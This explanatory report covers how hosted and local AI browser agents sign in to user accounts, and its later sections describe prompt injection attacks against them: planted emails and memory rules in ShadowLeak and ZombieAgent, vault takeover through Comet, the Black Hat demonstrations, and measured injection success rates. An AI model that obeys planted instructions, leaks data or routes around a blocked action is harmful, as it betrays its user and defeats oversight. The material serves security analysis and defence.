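Criminals steal session cookies on a large scale. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, a post on Google's security work, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe how malware such as LummaC2 reads cookies from a browser's files or memory and sends them to a server to be sold. They conclude that no operating system can reliably prevent this with software alone, since malware with enough access can read whatever the browser can read.

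With the user's consent, agent providers use the same property to copy session cookies to a remote browser, which Browser Use's *Web agent authentication* calls cookie syncing. A passkey does not prevent this, because the user has already signed in and the remote browser does not receive the passkey prompt. Copying the cookie is therefore the easiest way to give the agent access to an expense site that uses passkeys.

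### Renewing a cookie with a key

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is meant to make a copied cookie useless within minutes. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) is the first public draft of the standard, which Google engineers edit and Microsoft helped design. DBSC changes what happens after login and leaves the login itself unchanged.

After the user signs in, the site uses a response header to ask the browser to start a bound session. The browser creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which on Windows is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs with a key without releasing it. The browser uses the private key to sign the site's challenge and returns the signature with the public key, which the site stores with the session. The site also sets a second, short-lived cookie alongside the ordinary one.

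The browser renews that cookie without involving the page. Helme describes the process in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, based on his work for the monitoring service Report URI. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the request that needed it and contacts a refresh address on the site. The site sends a challenge, the browser returns it signed, and the site issues a new cookie. The browser then sends the original request. DPoP, which binds OAuth tokens to a key, needs a signature on every request, whereas DBSC needs one only at each renewal, so the short-lived cookie is still a bearer credential between renewals.

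A thief can use a stolen copy of that cookie only until it expires. Helme's *Introducing dbsc.dev* describes a test site he built with a cookie lifetime of three minutes. He could not go lower because he kept hitting the TPM's limit on signatures. Shorter lifetimes also mean more refreshes for the server to handle, which is a reason for a site with many users to choose a longer one.

Google has released DBSC in Chrome for Windows. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives version 145 as the first to support it, while Ackerman and colleagues give 146. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC has been on by default for customers of Google Workspace, the company's office suite, since 28 May. Chrome has since added support on macOS. Helme reports that Firefox and Safari don't support it. Browsers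 without DBSC ignore the header and use ordinary cookies, so a site can turn it on without locking anyone out, but it won't protect users of those browsers.

Few sites are known to use it. Google does for its own accounts, Report URI offers it to its customers, and the identity company Okta took part in the trials. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions. The design should reduce theft, but they give no figure, so it is hard to say how large the drop was or whether thieves moved on to accounts without the protection.

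DBSC also has gaps on machines that support it. Malware that stays on the laptop can keep using the browser and its key there. If a site still issues a long-lived cookie that is enough by itself, the thief can steal that cookie. Rubery's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, describes cases in which Chrome falls back to such a cookie.

### A copied cookie and a fresh login

Suppose the expense site adopts DBSC with a short-lived cookie that lasts ten minutes, and requires that cookie on every request. The employee signs in on her Windows laptop with her passkey, and four minutes after the last renewal she copies her cookies to the agent's remote browser. The agent can work for the remaining six minutes. The site then sends a challenge that the agent can't answer, because the key is in the laptop's TPM. The agent is signed out, possibly halfway through the form, while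 the employee's own session continues. In general, if the cookie lasts L minutes and is A minutes old when copied, the copy works for L − A minutes.

She could get around this by syncing again after each renewal, but her laptop would have to stay on to keep the session going. That would defeat much of the purpose of a hosted agent. It would also give her an unusually good way to cut off the agent, which would lose access within ten minutes of her closing the laptop.

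If the employee instead starts a new login inside the remote browser, the expense site would have to accept something other than a passkey, or the employee would need one of the forwarding methods. OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT, for example, takes a typed username, password and two-factor code, according to Notebookcheck. After the login, the site prompts the remote browser, which runs on the provider's machine, to create a key. If that browser supports DBSC and has hardware to store the key, the session is bound to the provider's server.

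This protects the employee if someone steals the provider's stored cookies, because the cookies stop working elsewhere within minutes. But the agent's access is as broad as before, and it can last as long as the provider keeps the machine and the site keeps the session. The agent's session is separate from the one on her laptop, so to cancel it she has to find it in the site's list of devices, if the site has one.

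Many hosted browsers will probably get no bound session. Google's releases cover Windows and macOS, while cloud servers commonly run Linux. Report URI tells its customers that on a machine without hardware key storage, Chrome registers no bound session and the login proceeds as normal. The provider's server then holds an ordinary cookie.

Providers also have a commercial reason to prefer ordinary cookies. Browser Use notes that its competitors save a customer's browser profile, including cookies, and reload it for the next task. This is convenient when each task may run on a different machine, but it would not work with a key that cannot leave its chip. A provider could instead keep the key in software and move it with the profile. The site could not detect this. Helme points out that DBSC gives the site a public key and a valid signature but no proof of where the private key is stored. Google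 is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware.

Work accounts may become harder for hosted agents to access. Ackerman and colleagues describe plans to tie a session at one site to the device key that the user's company sign-in service already holds. They also describe plans to bind sessions to keys that exist before the login, such as one on a hardware security key. An employer could then accept only sessions that start from a key it has issued. A copied cookie would stop working on every site behind the company login, and a new login on the provider's server would fail because the server lacks the right key, even if the employee had approved it.

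## Hosted agents start signing in to accounts, 2025 and 2026

Few sites or employers yet require keys like these. Elsewhere, a hosted agent can often sign in with a password and perhaps a one-time code, and its provider has to decide how the user should supply them. OpenAI changed its method several times between January 2025 and December 2026, and for some weeks in the summer of 2026 its new cloud browser could not sign in to anything.

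### Taking over the remote browser

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025), Operator took screenshots, and a model with GPT-4o's vision skills identified places in them where it could act, such as a button or a form. It needed no API, so in principle it could use the employee's expense site just as she does.

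To type a password, an agent like this needs it in the text its model works from, and that text can reappear in the model's output or in a log. OpenAI addressed this with a takeover mode, in which users controlled the remote browser while entering sensitive information and OpenAI promised not to view what they entered. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also limited Operator's tasks to keep it out of bank accounts and other high-security sites.

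On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own computer and, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), prompted the user to log in when necessary. It absorbed Operator, and OpenAI closed Operator's website. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login and asked the user to take control, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control. When the user gave control back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, though it sometimes had to ask again.

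Then the screenshots resumed, capturing whatever the account displayed. They stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI erased them from its systems within 90 days of the deletion. A limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors could view them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. Takeover mode would have hidden the employee's password, but screenshots of her past expense claims could still have been saved in her chat history.

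Cookies also persisted between sessions, and a user could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. The agent could therefore return to an account on a schedule with nobody present. OpenAI advised users to avoid sensitive logins or to log out when they had finished.

Companies with an Enterprise plan had to turn the agent on, and they could ask OpenAI to block particular websites. OpenAI's compliance log recorded the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so an auditor who found an employee's request to file a claim could not see what the agent clicked afterward.

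### A browser without logins

ChatGPT agent is no longer available. OpenAI directs its users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks that includes a cloud browser. When the browser appeared in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it accepted no credentials, used no password manager and completed no payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped. The browser saved cookies but could not use them to sign in.

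In this respect the new product could do less than Operator had done eighteen months earlier. It was also safer, because its browser could not sign in to accounts and so could not misuse them. Private information could still reach ChatGPT through connected apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT tracked a package by taking the details from a connected email account and looking them up on a public tracking page. This way, ChatGPT could have found the employee's hotel receipts, but she would have had to file the claim herself.

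### The sign-in added on 25 August 2026

The cloud browser gained sign-in on 25 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans. The current version of the help page, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, sets out how it works. On the employee's expense site, a first login would go like this:

1. ChatGPT asks her permission to open the site, unless she has changed the default setting.
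2. It reaches the login page and pauses.
3. A separate model reviews the sign-in request, and the place where her details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
4. ChatGPT shows her a sign-in form with the site's address and a preview of the page. She can also inspect the live site.
5. She enters her username and password, and a two-factor code if the site wants one. The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser. The model does not see them, and ChatGPT does not store them.
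6. The site accepts the login and sets a session cookie in the remote browser. ChatGPT resumes the task.
7. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or she clears it.

The review in step 3 has to provide some of the protection that a passkey would. A browser refuses to use a passkey on a false domain by a fixed rule, whereas the review depends on a model's judgement, for which OpenAI gives no error rate. The employee also can't rely on her own browser's address bar, because she types her password into ChatGPT, so she has to check the address that ChatGPT displays.

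Three settings control which sites the cloud browser may open:

- "Always ask", the default, makes ChatGPT request permission for each new site.
- "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT check the address itself and ask only if the address looks unsafe.
- "Always allow" opens everything, and OpenAI recommends against it.

The user can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting. These settings don't limit what ChatGPT does once it is inside a site. For that, OpenAI relies on a separate rule that ChatGPT must ask for confirmation before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other commitment, such as a booking or a payment.

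An expense claim probably falls under that rule, so the employee would have a chance to notice a claim for 4,000 euros. But ChatGPT decides which actions the rule covers, and the expense site does not enforce that decision. Reading is unlikely to be covered, so once signed in, ChatGPT could open every claim she has ever made without asking her again.

### What stays on OpenAI's machine

The sign-in form keeps the password from the model, so the model cannot repeat it, whatever instructions it comes across. If OpenAI keeps no copy, it also cannot use the password to start a new session later, and other accounts where the employee uses the same password are not exposed. These protections depend on OpenAI doing what it describes, because the password passes through its remote browser.

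Withholding the password also limits what a session can do on some sites. Many sites ask for the password again before they change an email address or add a payee, so an agent that has only the cookie cannot do either. Because the site enforces this check, the protection holds even if something goes wrong at OpenAI.

The cookie, however, now sits in the cloud browser, as Notebookcheck stresses. Some sites end a session a fixed time after login. Others end it after a set number of days without a visit, so the session never lapses if the agent returns by itself more often than that. With a limit of fourteen days and a weekly task, one login by the employee could last for years.

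The remote browser is at least separate from her own. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the agent therefore can't reach the user's open tabs, cookies, history or passwords. An agent with the expense site's cookie does not also get her bank's. It can collect more cookies over time, though, because each new login adds a session to the same browser.

This makes the ChatGPT account more valuable to a thief. Someone who takes it over may be able to give tasks to a browser already signed in to the employee's other accounts, without needing their passwords. She can protect the ChatGPT account with a passkey, even if her other sites accept only typed passwords from a remote browser. In September OpenAI also added a security history, which lists the time, location and device of recent sign-ins to the ChatGPT account. It covers activity on the OpenAI account,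 so she would still have to check the other sites herself.

On the day it added sign-in, OpenAI also announced that Plus and Pro users can set a task to start when a new Gmail message arrives. A stranger's email can then start a ChatGPT task at a time the user did not choose, although any action that requires approval waits until the user reviews it.

### Clearing cookies and ending a session

The employee signs the cloud browser out by opening its settings and clearing the data for one site or for all of them. This removes the cookie from the remote browser, which will get the login page on its next visit. OpenAI writes that this signs her out of the website, but the session probably remains valid on the website's server.

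The server keeps its own record of the session, and the cookie standard gives browsers no way to notify a server that they have deleted a cookie. The record normally lasts until it expires, someone logs out, or the site cancels it for another reason, such as a password change. OpenAI could have the cloud browser log out of the site before deleting the cookie, but its help page doesn't mention this step.

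This hardly matters if the deleted cookie was the only copy, because nobody can use the session that remains on the server. But if someone had already copied the cookie, the copy keeps working, even though the employee may believe she has shut the thief out. OpenAI gave more complete advice for ChatGPT agent, telling users to sign out of sites and also remove the cookies.

The employee can ask ChatGPT for a link to take over the cloud browser, press "log out" on the expense site, and then clear the data. If she clears the data first, the remote browser loses the cookie that identifies the session and can no longer log out of it. She then has to end the session from her own laptop, if the site lists open sessions or offers to sign out all devices. Many sites offer one of these options, so Notebookcheck's claim that users cannot sign the agent out from the website is too strong.

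Other controls in ChatGPT do less than they may appear to. Blocking the expense site should keep the agent away from it but doesn't remove the cookie. Disconnecting a password manager stops it from supplying more logins, but sessions that are already open should continue.

### Dots and saved passwords

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do without asking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

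At first only some subscribers could use dots, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of the intended work: a dot notices that a television the user bought is now 300 dollars cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The same announcement made dots available by default on Enterprise plans. In September they had been off by default there, as ChatGPT agent had been.

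Dots also gained access to saved logins on 2 December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security-advice site, describes the process. The login can come from ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected account at the password manager 1Password, or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the site's address and approves. The model does not see the password. 1Password had opened its sign-in to outside AI agents in October, as Dent (2026) reported in *1Password will let you hand your data security over*. Here it acts as a credential broker for the password but not for the session that follows.

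This takes less effort than typing a password, and the user can check the address in a program that does not belong to the agent's provider. But she approves the login once, not each visit, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI could promise not to store what users typed into the August form, but a login saved in ChatGPT Password Manager has to be stored somewhere. Xcelcor found no help page for the manager, so it could not tell readers how to remove a login.

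OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Dots ask before making a payment or a booking. OpenAI has also added a view that lists what a dot is doing and has done, which the user can compare with the site's own record.

A dot can also remember information from an account after losing access to it. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories. Even if the employee logged out of the expense site, cleared the cookie and changed her password, the dot might still remember what it had read there.

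### Hosted and local browsers

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is instead an extension that lets the Claude model operate the user's own Chrome browser. Her cookies stay on her laptop, and requests to the expense site come from her usual machine. A session bound to the laptop's security hardware keeps working. The agent needs no separate login on sites where she is already signed in, so it can reach all of them.

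1Password can fill in the form for a new login. According to 1Password, Claude signs in without seeing the password or the one-time code, but the integration does not support passkeys, and "sign in with Google" buttons may not work. Anthropic offers three permission modes for the extension. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, Claude keeps working, reviews each action itself and blocks any it judges unsafe.

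OpenAI has local browsers too. The ChatGPT desktop app has one where the user can sign in, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest Chrome instead if its extension can use a session already open there. Anthropic also has a cloud option. On Enterprise plans, the side panel of its extension runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, once an administrator has enabled Cowork in the cloud.

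| Product | Where the browser runs | How login works | How long it lasts | How the user ends it | What needs her approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025, now retired) | OpenAI's servers | She takes over and types | Cookies persist between sessions | Signs out of the site and removes cookies | High-impact actions; some sites require her to watch |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, since 25 August 2026 | OpenAI's servers | She fills in a form that the model cannot see | Until the session expires | Clears the site's data | New sites, by default; bookings, payments and similar commitments |
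| Dots, since 2 December 2026 | A cloud computer for each dot | She approves a saved login or fills in the form | Until the session expires | Clears the site's data | Payments and bookings; she makes transfers and password changes herself |
| Claude in Chrome | Her own computer | The agent uses her open sessions, or 1Password fills in a login | As long as her own session | Signs out in her own browser | Every action in manual mode; in automatic mode Claude does the review |

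For the expense claim, the hosted products let the employee close her laptop while the agent works, but she then has a second session to manage, on a machine she cannot inspect. With the local extension she has only one session to end, but her laptop has to stay on, and the employer has even less chance of telling Claude's clicks from hers.

### Signed requests from the agent's provider

Many websites block automated visitors, and OpenAI acknowledges that each site decides whether to admit the cloud browser. A site that wants to admit ChatGPT but keep out other bots can't identify it by the name a browser sends with each request, because any program can send any name.

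OpenAI's cloud browser therefore signs its requests under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a guide for website operators, explains that it uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an Internet standard from 2024. The sender selects certain parts of a request, such as its method and the site it is going to, writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result:

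signature = Sign(OpenAI's private key, selected parts of the request ‖ signing parameters).

Each request then carries three extra headers. "Signature" contains the signature itself. "Signature-Input" lists the parts of the request the sender signed and parameters such as a key identifier. "Signature-Agent" names chatgpt.com as the source. The website fetches OpenAI's public keys from a fixed location on chatgpt.com and uses them to check the signature against the same parts of the request it received. A program that only pretends to be ChatGPT fails the check because it doesn't have the private key. Genuine requests can also fail if a machine between OpenAI and the site removes one of the headers.

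Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host websites or filter their traffic, verify the signatures automatically, so most site owners only have to decide whether to let the agent in.

These companies recognise the cloud browser under names from OpenAI's earlier products, such as "ChatGPT Agent" and "ChatGPT Operator", which can cause trouble when a product changes. In its original guide, OpenAI told operators that the cloud browser could not sign in or complete payments. A shop that admitted it on that basis in July may, without changing any setting, have been admitting an agent with access to customers' accounts from 25 August. The signature shows which company's agent is calling but does not list what the agent can do.

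Even so, with Web Bot Auth the expense site can now record that a claim came from the employee's account through ChatGPT, because the session cookie identifies her and the signature identifies OpenAI. The site could also treat such requests differently, for example by letting the agent prepare a claim but requiring the employee to submit it from her own browser.

The signature does not show who gave the agent its task or what that person allowed it to do. Suppose the site receives three claims from the employee's account. She asked her agent to file the first, for 380 euros. Her agent filed the second, for 4,000 euros, after misreading her instructions. A thief filed the third by giving her stolen password to the cloud browser in his own ChatGPT account. All three requests carry a valid cookie for the employee and a valid signature from OpenAI. To find out which claim she wanted, her employer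 would have to ask her or get the records from OpenAI.

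## Attacks through the content a signed-in agent reads

A stranger could cause a fourth claim to reach the expense site, with the same valid cookie and signature, by sending the employee an email. Her agent reads the email while looking for hotel receipts, follows an instruction hidden in it, and submits the claim through the session it already has. This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never holds a credential, unlike a thief who takes a stored token.

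### The rule that keeps websites apart

Since 1995 browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site's pages from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address. Suppose the employee has her expense site open in one tab and a stranger's page in another. The stranger's page may be able to make her browser send a request to the expense site, with her cookie attached, but its code cannot read the reply.

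The same-origin policy restricts web pages, but a person using the browser can still read a figure on her bank's site and type it into a form on another site. An agent that operates a browser can do the same. It reads both sites as text, and what it reads on one can end up in what it writes on the other. If a stranger's page gets the agent to follow an instruction, it can therefore reach data that the page's own code cannot. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a post on a security consultancy's blog, reports a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read another site's data.

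*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security research firm Trail of Bits, describes how the damage from an injected instruction depends on what else the agent can do. The instruction alone can plant false information in a chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the chat's contents, and if it can fetch private data as well, the attacker can obtain that too. The employee's agent has both abilities once she connects her mailbox and lets it browse the web, even if she has not signed it in to any website.

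### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware demonstrated this in 2025 against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Radware's attack, *ShadowLeak*, started with a planted email and relied on the Gmail connection the user had approved and the agent's ability to open web pages. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent read the planted email with the rest, took a name and address from a message about an HR matter, and sent them to a server chosen by the attacker. The user did not have to open the email or click anything, and nothing on the screen showed the leak. The agent refused early versions of the attack, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests on a mailbox the researchers had prepared.

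A read-only Gmail scope would not have prevented this. A web request can carry data to whoever runs the server, so an agent allowed to read mail and open any page can in effect send the contents of that mail anywhere.

In earlier attacks, such as Aim Security's EchoLeak, the data leaked when the user's own device displayed something. In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's web filter and the monitoring software on its laptops had no traffic to inspect. Chat products often restrict the sites from which they display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. Radware argues that the same approach would work through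 Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and other connections, but it demonstrated only Gmail.

Its successor, ZombieAgent, got past OpenAI's protections against such attacks. Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. OpenAI had patched it on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The attack could start from an email, a document or a web page. It used the user's connected accounts and ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default, as Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes. It planted a rule in that memory, and the agent then carried out hidden actions each time the user gave it work, without any further message from the attacker.

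Radware adds that the attack could spread by having the agent write to the victim's contacts. Pascal Geenens, the company's head of threat intelligence, said attackers were already exploiting the lack of visibility into such agents, but Radware named no victim in its announcement.

Planted memory makes an attack harder to clean up after. Even if the employee deleted the email and disconnected her mailbox, the rule would still be there when she next gave the agent access to something, unless she had found and removed it. ZombieAgent predates dots, so it doesn't show that they have the same weakness. But if a stranger did plant a rule in a dot's memory, the user would have trouble finding it, because she cannot view individual memories.

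### Comet and the 1Password vault

On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed a family of attacks it calls PleaseFix. The name comes from ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to persuade people to paste in a harmful command. PleaseFix targets the agent instead of a person. Zenity's example was Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's browser, which runs on the user's own computer.

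The attack came through a calendar invitation and began when the user asked Comet to accept it. In one version, Comet read files on the computer, sent their contents to an outside server, and still gave the user the expected answer.

In the other version, Comet used an open 1Password session. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reports that the agent searched the vault, revealed stored passwords and sent them out. In a further test, it changed the account's master password and collected the details needed to recover the account, which gave the attacker control of the vault and locked out its owner.

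The researchers did not need a flaw in 1Password, and 1Password attributed the root cause to how Perplexity's browser carries out instructions. The case still shows a limit to the protection a credential broker can provide. When 1Password fills in a login for a dot, it keeps the password from the model, but in the Comet tests the vault was a website where the user had already signed in, so the agent could read it as she could.

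Perplexity fixed the browser problem before Zenity published its findings. It also tightened Comet's confirmation requirements for sensitive actions and let companies turn the agent off on chosen sites. 1Password added options to disable automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before it fills in a password. According to *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity's researchers got around Perplexity's block on local files twice and reported both cases to Perplexity.

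Other teams found similar problems that summer. In June the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, into bypassing their safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In July *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had each broken an AI agent within ten days.

### Five browser agents at Black Hat

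Zenity presented the full set of PleaseFix attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. It had tested five browser agents, and the table gives one demonstration for each.

| Agent | Entry point | Authority used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | An email, when the user asked for a summary of her inbox | Her open sessions | Copied her Gmail, shared her Google Drive, took over her Slack, X and Claude accounts |
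| Comet (Perplexity) | A calendar invitation | Her files and unlocked password manager | Stole files and took over the password vault |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | A link under a social media post | Her WhatsApp session | Sent phishing messages from her account |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | False entries planted in her browsing history | Her session at Amazon's cloud service | Deleted running servers |
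| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | False entries planted in her browsing history | Access to her browsing history | Leaked that history |

In another test, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon basket and entered the attacker's address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from checking out, so Atlas asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order.

Zenity shared its findings with all five companies before publishing them. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some issued fixes and others argued that the agents were working as intended. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away," and the company's review of the conference calls the pattern structural (Zenity, 2026).

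Zenity also announced $125 million in new funding that week, and it has an interest in showing the most alarming cases. The demonstrations show what a prepared attacker could do to these products at the time, but not how often attacks fail or how many people have encountered one outside a laboratory.

### From the user's browser to the provider's

All five agents work in the user's own browser, and OpenAI's cloud browser was not among them. Some of the results depend on the agent running in the user's browser. Zenity took full control of computers through Comet and Gemini by using developer tools running on those computers, which a cloud browser cannot reach. A cloud browser also cannot reach files on the employee's laptop or use sessions that exist only in her own browser.

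An attack that crosses from one account to another should also work in a cloud-hosted browser. If that browser is signed in to both a user's webmail and her expense site, the same model reads strangers' messages and acts in her employer's system, just as it would if the browser ran on her own machine.

A mailbox is a particularly risky account to include, because other sites send their password-reset links there. Zenity took over the Slack, X and Claude accounts through the victim's own password resets. A hosted agent with access to her mail could in principle do the same for accounts she never signed it in to. OpenAI's rule that the user must take over for password changes is meant to prevent this, but Slack and X do not enforce it. The Amazon case also applies to hosted agents, since one signed in to Amazon would find the same shopping assistant there. False history entries would matter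 only if the hosted agent consults its browsing history.

A hosted agent is more exposed in other respects. Its traffic bypasses the employer's monitoring, as in ShadowLeak, and it can work when nobody is watching, sometimes triggered by a stranger's email. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent are the closest evidence for hosted agents because both ran on OpenAI's servers, although they used connected accounts rather than a signed-in remote browser.

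### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic tested its models in Claude Cowork on 110 browser scenarios not used in training. The testers chose scenarios in which the agent always came across the attack, and gave the attacker ten tries at each, or 1,100 per model. They ran the test once with the injection safeguards off and once in auto mode, which uses probes to look for planted instructions in what the agent reads and a separate classifier to block dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

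| Model | Tries that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Tries that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer gets the configuration with everything off. Without auto mode, a customer has the probes but not the classifier, and the table has no figure for that combination. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome succeeded in a mode that asks the user before acting, so it does not contradict the zeros for auto mode.

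An unrelated safety measure caused most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a filter detects a possible cyberattack or biological risk, Anthropic passes the request to an older model. This happened in about 16% of the tries, and those tries accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of all tries, or roughly 121, and 20 of them succeeded, a rate of about one in six. When Fable 5.1 answered directly, fewer than one in a hundred succeeded.

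This test also reused attacks that Anthropic's testers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. In the same system card's coding tests, which allowed 200 tries per scenario, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of tries. A version trained for longer succeeded in 56.87%, which the probes reduced to 12.80%. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older fallback model. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it attacked. The result is still a reason not to treat the zeros in the browser table as permanent.

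Anthropic did not publish separate rates for every product. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Gray Swan runs a benchmark of several developers' models, which it built with the British and American government institutes for AI security. It contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interface use. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes but with Anthropic's general filters, and tested the other models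 as publicly offered. In graphical interfaces, the setting closest to a browser, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1%.

This benchmark changes as attackers improve. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at its release. In the September results, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase, though part of it may come from a change in how the test included Anthropic's filters.

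There is less evidence about OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI, which would mean about 29 of every 1,000 test cases failed. The score is not comparable with Anthropic's rates, which come from different attacks and a different number of tries. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

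### A small rate over many attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The rows below use the Fable 5 rate in auto mode, the Fable 5.1 rate with safeguards off, and a rate from an older Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.5 with improved browser safeguards.

| Rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Expected successes in 1,000 mailboxes |
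|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% | 0.9 |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2.64% | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% | 26 |

Tries against the same target are not independent. At 2.64% per try, the formula predicts that ten tries would break 23% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke only 9%. It succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in most. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 tries, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the tries had been independent, the rate would have passed 78% after eight.

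The last column doesn't depend on that assumption. An attacker can send one email to a thousand people whose agents summarize their mail, and the expected number of successes is a thousand times the success rate. This favours the attacker, who doesn't need to get into any particular mailbox. But real attackers face disadvantages that the tests remove. They usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and sending more messages gives the provider more chances to notice.

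The zeros in Anthropic's browser test are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.27%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 1,100 independent tries. The real uncertainty is larger, because the tries came in groups of ten on the same scenario.

### Confirmation prompts, site limits and checking models

A confirmation prompt helps only if it covers the harmful step and the user understands it. ShadowLeak only needed Deep Research to read mail and open a page, and Deep Research did not ask before doing either. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode that asks before acting. In the Amazon case, the block on checking out stopped Atlas itself, but the shop accepted an order through its own assistant. If the shop had asked the customer to confirm each new delivery address, whoever placed the order, that check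 would have covered both routes.

Restricting which sites an agent can visit can block access to the attacker's server, and the cloud browser's default permission request lets the user refuse an unfamiliar address. But an agent signed in to webmail can also send data out through the mailbox, which the user has already allowed it to access. Site restrictions must also cover every route to a blocked location, which Perplexity's block on local files initially failed to do.

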